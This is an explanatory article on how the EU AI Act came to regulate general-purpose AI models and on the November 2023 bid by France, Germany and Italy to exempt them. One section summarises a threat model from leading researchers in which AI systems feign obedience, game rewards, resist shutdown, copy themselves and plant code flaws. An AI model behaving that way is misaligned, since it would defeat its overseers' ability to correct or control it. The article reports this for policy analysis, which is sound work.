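# AI scientists' advocacy for foundation model rules in the EU AI Act

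## General-purpose AI models and the making of the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023, while EU institutions were settling its final text, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed to exempt foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, from its binding rules. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and other leading AI researchers publicly objected. The proposed exemption failed, and the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union imposes binding duties on companies that develop such models, with the heaviest duties on those that develop the most capable ones.

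Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All three had warned of dangers including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

### Foundation models

Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term "foundation model" in 2021. They meant a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, according to *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Training usually relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of its training data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The resulting model can translate, summarise, draft emails and answer questions, whereas a bank's model for predicting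 which borrowers will default performs only that task.

These models stand out in large part because of their scale, which has grown quickly. BERT, a very large language model for 2019, had 340 million parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, or word fragments. Llama 2, from 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

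Training at that scale is expensive, so many companies build on someone else's model instead. Some run a local copy, while others use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. They can often also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. In 2023, Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4 for Bing Chat, Duolingo for a language-learning product, Khan Academy for its Khanmigo tutor, and Be My Eyes for an assistant for blind people.

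European civil society groups quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that one general-purpose system could underlie several hundred applications, and warned that any failure in it would reappear in all of them. This warning is a little too strong, since companies can filter out some bad outputs before their customers see them, though those using a model through an API cannot fundamentally change it.

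The European Parliament used the term "foundation model" in its June 2023 version of the Act, as did most people in that year's debate. The final text instead uses "general-purpose AI model", which the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* treats as a new name for the same thing. The Act defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many downstream systems. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds a rough threshold by which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision. BERT has too few parameters to meet this threshold.

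### The model and the system built on it

GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that has run on it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Lawmakers made a similar distinction, giving a user interface as their example of what turns a model into a system. The model and the rest of the system can also change separately. The original ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had adjusted with chat-specific data, as CSET's *What are generative AI, large language models, and foundation models?* explains. OpenAI later used GPT-4 in the same product.

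The boundary between AI systems and AI models is less clear in official documents. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They illustrate the problem with a case from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added new disclosures, which changed the system but not the model, where traces of the data may well have remained.

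The distinction between AI systems and models determines who has to comply. The Act defines a provider as a company or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. OpenAI is the provider of both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Duolingo is a downstream company, meaning one that builds a product on another company's model, and it is the provider of that product. (The Act's own term, "downstream provider", also covers firms that build systems on their own models.) Rules for systems alone would bind Duolingo for its product and OpenAI for ChatGPT, but no one for GPT-4 itself.

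There are practical arguments for regulating either the model's developer or the downstream company that builds a product on it. The downstream company knows what its product is for and can fit the safeguards to that use, while a developer that releases a model for download may be unable to see how others use it. But the downstream company depends on facts about the model's training and testing that only the developer has. No single downstream company is well placed to deal with a danger that comes from the model's own abilities rather than from a particular use.

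### A law designed around uses

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a form of product-safety law, with duties that increase with the risk of the use. *AI Act*, the Commission's public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. Practices at the highest level are banned, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal but closely regulated. They include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and running safety components in critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage their risks and show before sale that the systems meet the law's requirements. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Most other applications, including spam filters and AI in video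 games, fall into the lowest level and carry no such duties.

A system's place on this scale depends largely on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, describes the resulting problem as fitting technologies with multiple, shifting purposes into a framework meant for narrowly defined ones. An intended purpose can be general, but the entries on the high-risk list are all specific, so a model that can do almost anything is not covered by the list until somebody directs it to a listed use.

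If a company built and sold a CV-sorting tool based on GPT-4, the 2021 proposal would have classed the tool as high-risk and made the company responsible for meeting the requirements. The company's contract with OpenAI would have determined what OpenAI had to do. If the company needed to know, for example, how GPT-4 had performed on names from different ethnic groups, it would have had to negotiate with OpenAI for that information.

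OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The surprise was only partial, because the member states' governments were already finishing a set of rules for general-purpose AI. Their text dealt with AI systems. Parliament's text of June 2023 went further and put duties on the developers of the models underlying those systems. The three governments set out to remove those duties.

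The final Act puts general-purpose models in a category of their own, alongside its four risk levels. Within that category, lawmakers singled out models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Lawmakers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measurable proxy for its capability. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, is legally presumed to carry systemic risk.

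### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law and is the only institution that can propose it. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers represent the 27 national governments, each work out amendments to the draft. The law passes only if both adopt the same text.

Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months. The government holding it chairs most of the Council's meetings and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all 27, within a mandate they have agreed. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, so Spanish officials had to find a deal on the AI Act.

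Most of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Commission has no formal vote there, but it supplies technical advice and has considerable influence. Any deal must then be turned into a full legal text, which Parliament and the Council must approve. A Council presidency therefore gains little by accepting terms that the other governments will later reject.

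Governments that want to shift the Council's position during this process often circulate a non-paper, an informal discussion document with no official status. It lets them try out an idea without committing to it. France, Germany and Italy put forward their November 2023 proposal in this form. Its influence came from the three countries' votes in the Council.

### What three large states can block

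The Council adopts most laws, the AI Act among them, by qualified majority. As the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* sets out, a text passes if it meets two conditions at once:

- At least 55% of member states vote for it. Since 55% of 27 is 14.85, that means 15 states.
- The states in favour have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Opponents can try to block a text by number of states, which takes 13, or by population, which is easier for large countries. In the official population shares for 2023, listed in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), Germany had 18.59% of the EU's population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, or 47.07% together. The other 24 states had 52.93%, about 54 million people short of the 65% threshold.

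The three states had more than enough population to block the Act, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. If only three vote against, the text passes regardless of their population. The rule prevents a few of the largest countries from controlling the Council, but the requirement is easy to meet because the fourth state can be any size. Malta, with 0.12% of the population, would have been enough, even if it had only abstained, since an abstention counts as a vote against.

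| States against or abstaining, all others in favour | Number of states | Population share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 52.93% | Text passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 52.81% | Text fails |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Croatia | 4 | 64.26% | Text fails |

Germany and France could have blocked the text without Italy (last row). They had 33.75% between them, so two small partners with a combined share of more than 1.25% would have been enough.

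This does not show that a fourth government was ready to join them, and a government that dislikes one chapter of a law may still prefer the law to nothing. The Council approved the final Act unanimously in May 2024. In November 2023, however, the Spanish presidency had to negotiate with Parliament without knowing how the Council would vote, and aware that one more defection could block the whole text.

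### Timeline

The Act's provisions began to apply in stages. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the main dates.

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the Act.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council agrees its position, with rules for general-purpose AI systems.
- **June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position, with duties for providers of foundation models.
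- **November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy propose to exempt foundation models from binding rules, and AI scientists publish letters against the idea.
- **9 December 2023:** Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement after three days of talks.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament passes the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council gives its approval.
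- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** The first bans on prohibited practices start to apply.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the code of practice, a voluntary document by which providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply.
- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes to simplify the Act.
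- **8 July 2026:** Parliament and the Council amend the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **2 December 2026:** A further ban takes effect, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

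## Calls to bring general-purpose models into the Act, 2021 to October 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose AI, and outsiders pointed out the omission long before ChatGPT was released. During the public consultation that summer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked that the Act cover systems with many possible uses. The member states' governments took up the question in the autumn and at first explicitly left general-purpose AI out.

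### Drafts before ChatGPT

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, circulated a new Article 52a that November. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), Slovenian officials reasoned that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. If another company marketed such a system for a high-risk use, that company would become the provider and take on the duties, and the original developer would have none.

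The Future of Life Institute criticised this division of labour in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, a brief from May 2022. It gave the example of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. The institute argued that if a model can surprise its own developers, a downstream company with less information is unlikely to anticipate its risks. It also feared that competition would suffer, because companies might hesitate to build on these systems and leave innovation to the developers.

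France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted Article 52a and placed duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. Because general-purpose systems lacked an intended purpose, French officials added a rule that their providers should read "intended purpose" in the high-risk requirements as the system's possible high-risk uses.

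Providers would have had to manage risks, check their training data, write instructions, ensure accuracy and cybersecurity, keep technical documentation for ten years, and assess their own compliance. The French text applied these duties even to a company that released only a pre-trained model for others to fine-tune. It left out two requirements for ordinary high-risk systems, automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because both depend heavily on how people use the system.

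There were two large exemptions, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for any provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to make this disclaimer in good faith, and could not rely on it if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even with these conditions, the disclaimer could have removed most of a developer's obligations.

The Czech presidency finished the Council's text in the second half of 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on 18 November to send ministers a version that applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. France, Germany and Italy were therefore on record as accepting some binding rules twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

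The terms they had accepted were vague, however. The requirements would apply only through an implementing act, a detailed follow-up rule that the Commission would adopt after consulting and studying the likely effects. The member states would keep the final say over it. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislative process. The disclaimer exception also remained.

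### Present harms and the April 2023 brief

Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) made the disclaimer a main target in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West ran the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Alex Hanna worked at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with its founder Timnit Gebru, another co-author, who had earlier co-led Google's ethical AI team. They published the brief in April 2023 with 57 institutional and individual signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Myers West said discussions about the brief had begun before ChatGPT came out, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*.

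The brief bases its case on harms that researchers had already observed. General-purpose models had produced hate speech against minorities and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. These faults come from the developer's choices about data and design, so only the developer can properly correct them.

Kak and colleagues also argued that if the law applies only to finished applications, a developer can profit from a downstream product while a smaller company is held responsible for what goes wrong. They compared the Council's disclaimer to online privacy notices, which hardly anybody reads. Myers West told Hendrix that the arrangement could give the parties plausible deniability.

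The brief's proposals applied regardless of how powerful a model was. It called for a broad definition of general-purpose AI that would cover chatbots, facial recognition, and statistical tools for predicting health risks or allocating welfare benefits. It also called for scrutiny from data collection onwards and warned that a few fixed benchmarks would turn compliance into box-ticking. Loss of control was not part of its argument.

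### Parliament's Article 28b

The two lawmakers leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, promised in April 2023 to write rules specifically for foundation models. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In Article 28b of its amendments, the European Parliament (2023) set out what the provider of a foundation model would have to do before releasing it:

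- Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with methods such as the involvement of independent experts, and document the risks that remain.
- Use only training data that has gone through suitable checks, including checks for bias.
- Design and test the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity.
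- Limit energy use and waste.
- Give downstream companies the documentation and instructions they need to meet their own duties.
- Run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

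This went well beyond the Council's text, since the duties were written into the law itself and applied to the model however it was used. They also applied to open-source releases, and a disclaimer would not have exempted a model from them.

"Corrigibility" is an unusual word in a product-safety law. AI safety researchers use it for a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. Parliament did not define the term or say what level was appropriate, so its practical effect would have depended on later guidance. Most of the article reflects the concerns of the April brief more than worries about uncontrollable models.

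Supporters of the article still found weak points in it. Maximilian Gahntz, who had also worked on the April brief, described some in Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), an August letter to Parliament's negotiators. Gahntz noted that developers often write the benchmarks used to judge their own models. Parliament had called for independent experts without saying what made an expert independent. Gahntz also questioned the definition of a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale", because it ignored the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

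### Appeals from open-source researchers and business

Many European AI researchers thought Parliament was going too far. Their main appeal was *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which LAION sent in spring 2023, while Parliament was still working on its text. LAION is a German nonprofit that assembles large open datasets, including one used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The letter's supporters included Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a neural network design that dominated language processing before today's models, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

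LAION accepted regulation in principle but objected to treating every foundation model as high-risk. A university or volunteer group that publishes a model has no contract with the people who later modify it, and cannot afford the compliance staff of a large company. Strict rules could therefore leave Europe dependent on a few foreign firms with closed models. LAION asked for open-source exemptions from rules meant for closed commercial services, duties in proportion to risk, and public supercomputers on which researchers could study large models under supervision.

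LAION argued for open models on safety grounds, saying that outsiders can audit them and find their faults. This is a good argument for the harms in the April brief, where secrecy about training data is much of the problem. It is less convincing for a model that is dangerous in itself, since the developer cannot take back the copies after publishing it.

At the end of June, after Parliament's vote, executives from European industry wrote an open letter to representatives of the European Commission. The German version, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*, lists 163 signatories, including the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom and the three founders of Mistral AI, a new French developer of foundation models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and the three were now on different sides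 of the debate.

The signatories complained that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use. They predicted high compliance costs and liability risks, and expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw. They did not oppose safety measures in principle, and named transparency, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release as matters to examine. They proposed limiting the law to general principles and letting an expert EU body work out the details in dialogue with business.

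One of their reasons was that so little was known about the real risks of generative AI. That October, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors drew the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty.

### The argument from loss of control

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and 22 co-authors published on 24 October 2023, was mainly about models that did not yet exist. Besides Russell, the co-authors included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University (another Turing Award winner), the computer scientist Dawn Song, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which explains some steps more fully.

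"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also covers misuse and social harms, but its most distinctive argument concerns autonomous systems, which plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not autonomous when OpenAI released it, but within months developers had adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software. Companies were openly working to make AI systems more autonomous.

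An autonomous system might acquire a goal its developers never wanted, either by accident or because somebody deliberately gave it a harmful one. Developers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues point out in the *Science* version that the reward usually fails to capture everything the developers intend. For instance, a model rewarded when people approve of its answers may learn to give pleasing answers instead of unwelcome truths. Training also cannot cover every situation, so a system may behave well in all the cases its developers tried and then pursue a different goal in one they did not foresee.

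The developers might not notice, because in 2023 they could not reliably work out a large model's goals from its internal calculations and had to rely on trial and error. More capable models are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for example by producing false but convincing answers, and a future model might learn to feign obedience. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and developers had often discovered new abilities only during training or after release.

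A system pursuing the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since shutting it down or retraining it would stop it from achieving that goal. It would not need malice or a fear of death to resist, because almost any goal is easier to reach with money, allies and continued operation. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system might win people's trust, acquire funds, influence decision-makers, or copy itself across servers as computer worms do. Since AI already helped write much of the world's software, it might also plant security flaws in code to exploit later.

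People could lose control without such scheming. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or an army that checks every decision will fall behind competitors that do not. Each might hand over a little more authority until AI systems run much of the economy and nobody can easily take that authority back. The paper included human extinction among the worst outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues gave no probability for any of this. Researchers had good examples of systems exploiting badly chosen rewards, but much thinner evidence of deliberate resistance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that some of these failures had so far appeared only in theoretical models, and by May 2024 they had revised this to say only in theory or laboratory experiments. Their case for acting early did not require the worst outcome to be likely. They argued that preparing too soon would do far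 less harm than being unprepared, and that governments could not wait for proof if the harm might be irreversible.

If the argument is right, a law based on intended uses misses the source of the danger, because a disclaimer against high-risk uses does not change a goal that a model acquired in training. Even Article 28b might have come too late. Its duties had to be met before a provider put a model on the market, but a dangerous model could cause harm while still inside the company developing it.

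### What the paper asked of governments

The requests followed from this concern with development. Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for a small number of the most powerful systems, and light treatment for small, predictable models and academic research. For advanced models, they asked governments to:

- require developers to register models and report incidents, and protect whistleblowers;
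- monitor the development of models and the use of supercomputers;
- obtain access to advanced systems before release, to test whether they can copy themselves, break into computers or help people make pandemic pathogens;
- set national and international safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities;
- hold developers and owners legally responsible for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

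The paper called for stronger powers over exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that might escape human control. It said governments should be ready to license the development of these models, pause it if worrying abilities appear, restrict access, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a state. Until regulation arrived, it said, companies should publicly commit to specific safety measures if their models reached specific danger levels. It also called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

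The *Science* version has more on audits. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of a model's development, and to be able to inspect its internal workings and fine-tune it. They also asked for safety cases, in which a developer must present evidence that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, so regulators could act without first showing that a model was dangerous.

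Licensing drew the most criticism. TIME reported the objection that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", because only developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. His answer holds as long as regulators set the right threshold and keep it. Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies and that tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants still open every year. This comparison is weaker, because the rules for sandwich shops are familiar and fairly cheap to follow, while nobody yet knew what a licence for an advanced model would involve.

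### The Spanish presidency's tiers

The April brief and the October paper both held that developers should have duties of their own, but they emphasized different risks. The brief emphasized existing harms, which were a reason to cover a very wide range of models, while the paper emphasized loss of control, which was a reason to concentrate on a few. In October, Spain proposed a tiered approach that could accommodate both positions.

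Press accounts of the unpublished draft describe three groups:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All foundation models | Document training and testing, give information to downstream companies, respect copyright and summarise the training content |
| Very capable foundation models | The duties above, plus regular attempts by approved outside experts to make the model misbehave, independent compliance checks, and a system for finding and reducing risks |
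| General-purpose systems used at scale | Testing by outside experts, and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

The last group covered systems that were built on foundation models and had a very large number of users in the EU. A widely used chatbot could therefore face extra duties even if its underlying model was not among the most capable.

The tiers were considerably better for open-source developers and small companies than Article 28b, which had put the same core duties on every foundation model. The rules for the middle group were also closer to the October paper's proposals than any earlier draft, since outsiders would test the most capable models. But Spain did not propose licences for developing those models or a power to halt training.

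The presidency later wrote its scheme into draft articles and sent them to the other governments on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The duties for the most capable models no longer included testing by approved outsiders. Providers of these models still had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, and could show compliance by following a code of practice.

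Agreement seemed close on 24 October 2023, when negotiators for Parliament and the Council broadly accepted the tiered approach at a trilogue. Bengio and his co-authors published their paper the same day.

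## The French, German and Italian proposal to exempt foundation models, November 2023

The agreement of 24 October lasted about two weeks. In early November the negotiators were still arguing over who would set the criteria for deciding which foundation models counted as the most powerful. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Spanish presidency wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself. Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for these models.

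### How the talks broke down

The objections came up on 9 November in the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials prepare the governments' common position. The next day Parliament's negotiators met the Spanish presidency to discuss foundation models and learned that it had no clear mandate. The negotiators left together, reportedly two hours early, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, would have put the Act's chances that day at 0 to 10%. By the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50%, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

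Spain could not count on outvoting the three governments, because a fourth might join them. Mangin wrote in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that several states were opposed, but named only France and Germany. On 16 November, Mistral told the technology news site TechCrunch that the Netherlands and Denmark also had doubts (*France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*). Either country would have completed a blocking minority, but Mistral had an interest in making the opposition look broad.

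France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quoted an unnamed Parliament official calling the non-paper "a declaration of war". By 21 November, Table.Media saw no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models.

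### What the non-paper proposed

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) starts from the principle that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such". The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose systems but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models underlying them. For those models, they proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process and the approach of the draft Act's Article 69, which encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk list.

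The scheme had four parts:

- Every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. It might give the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- A European AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards.
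- Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which would make suspected violations public.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could then design a system of sanctions, after an impact assessment.

The same scheme would apply to all foundation models, since the three governments explicitly opposed two tiers.

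The model card was the only compulsory element of the proposal. Its contents would follow developers' own best practices, and a developer that published none would initially have faced no penalty. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies could choose whether to sign up to the codes, which would bind those that did. The later sanctions would have covered only transparency, so an accurate card for a poorly secured model would not have triggered them.

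The three governments did not call their proposal an exemption, and it was only a partial one. The Act would still have covered products such as ChatGPT, though not GPT-4 itself, as Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. Companies would have had no enforceable duties as model developers. The law would not have required OpenAI to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it found or report serious incidents unless OpenAI itself used the model in a regulated product. For the dangers that Bengio and his co-authors had described in October, which come from a model's own goals and abilities, the proposal was close to a complete exemption.

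Agence Europe called the proposal a U-turn, which was true of France at least. In May 2022, French officials had drafted obligations for companies that released only a pre-trained model.

### The case for regulating uses

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared foundation models with C, a programming language used to write much of the world's software. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Governments ban the malware instead, and companies protect their networks. Mensch considered language models a more abstract kind of programming language and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified a new legal framework.

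There was a more substantial argument behind the comparison. A foundation model has no single purpose, so a regulator cannot test it for every use. A company that wants to know whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital has to test it on the hospital's task, because a list of the training data is not enough to establish that. If the law holds the company selling the hospital product to strict safety standards, that company will prefer developers who offer good testing tools, controls and guarantees, so developers will have to compete on safety. The regulator can leave the technical methods to the developers, which also leaves small developers free to find cheaper ones.

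Mensch presented this to TechCrunch as a demand for hard law. He dismissed the American companies' voluntary commitments as not serious and said any outside body checking the technology should be fully independent and well funded. Mistral's stated position was therefore stricter on products than the non-paper, and it did not support the code of conduct the three governments relied on.

The argument works well for faults that appear in a particular use, such as mistakes in medical summaries, but much less well for abilities that no customer would think to test. A company building a recipe app has no reason to find out whether the underlying model can help somebody make a pathogen. The comparison with C also fails for such abilities, because a C program does what somebody wrote it to do, whereas a model acquires abilities in training that its developers may discover only after release.

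Fixed costs were another concern, because a small developer may have to pay nearly as much as a large one for testing, documentation and legal advice, with far less revenue to cover it. Mistral had 22 employees and had raised €105 million, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had recently announced $500 million in funding. According to Taylor Wessing, both feared a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors just as they were trying to catch up.

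This was a reasonable objection to the uniform duties in Parliament's Article 28b, but a weaker one to Spain's tiers, whose heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on large American companies. The three governments' reply, according to The Decoder, was that they worried customers would trust the smaller European providers less if only the large ones had to follow a code. That worry implies that customers see some value in regulation, so a European developer could gain from complying.

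Mensch later found the final Act "perfectly manageable" (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The final duties were lighter than those in Parliament's text, so this does not prove the earlier fears wrong. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by March 2025 Mensch thought the Act might have been premature but that market fragmentation was a bigger problem for Europe.

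Opponents of the tiers also doubted that anyone could determine which models belonged in the top one. Mensch complained that the Spanish draft had no criterion beyond the words "very capable". He thought the least bad method was to test models after training, and the second best was a compute threshold. He said the US executive order on AI was at least clear because it used such a threshold.

Lastly, some objected to rewriting a product-safety law so late in the process. Critics of the tiered approach called it "regulation within regulation". Yann LeCun complained that the rules for foundation models had been "added late in the text". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, replied that the rules dated back to May 2022. Marcus was right about the subject as a whole, which had been in Council drafts since 2021, but the tiers were only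 weeks old when the talks collapsed.

### LeCun, O and the op-ed

LeCun was the best-known scientist to oppose binding rules for foundation models. He joined Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, in an op-ed that ran in Les Échos, the Financial Times, Handelsblatt, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung and TechCrunch. According to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*, more than 150 researchers, entrepreneurs and business leaders signed the op-ed, which warned that over-regulating generative AI would kill innovation. LeCun had also signed the separate June letter to the Commission, which O had helped to organise.

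O and his allies wanted to replace the binding duties on model developers with a voluntary code. In a LinkedIn post, O predicted that the proposed rules would probably prevent European companies from using models as good as their foreign competitors' and might be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty". This goes further than the argument about Mistral's costs, because O was assuming that American developers would withhold their best models from Europe.

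Both men had a commercial interest in the outcome. LeCun worked for Meta, which developed foundation models, and O held shares in Mistral. Their arguments could still be right, but the list of signatures is poor evidence of how AI researchers were divided, because the signatories included executives and investors as well as scientists. In LAION's spring appeal, researchers had asked for open-source exemptions and proportionate duties, which are closer to Spain's tiers than to the non-paper.

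### Where the industry groups differed

Business groups issued several statements between late October and the end of November. The first was the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), written jointly with Aleph Alpha and two other companies. The German and French industry associations BDI and MEDEF wrote to the negotiators against the two-tier approach, as Table.Media reported on 17 November. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), on behalf of digital industry associations from across Europe, appeared after the non-paper, as did a letter from six technology associations that DOT Europe (2023) published. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small companies and start-ups, issued a statement on 30 November.

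They all disliked the proposed tiers, but they disagreed on what developers should have to do:

| Group and date | Duties for foundation models in general | Stricter duties for some models |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Forum with Aleph Alpha, 24 October | Documentation, internal red-teaming and cooperation with authorities | Yes, for closed models: outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards |
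| DigitalEurope, 23 November | Transparency standards only | No, because nobody can measure "high impact" |
| DOT Europe and five others, 27 November | A formal way to share information with downstream companies | Objected to the proposed criteria and asked for any measure to follow scientific consensus |
| German AI Association, 30 November | A short, clearly defined list of minimum duties, mainly towards downstream companies | No, without clear and lasting criteria |

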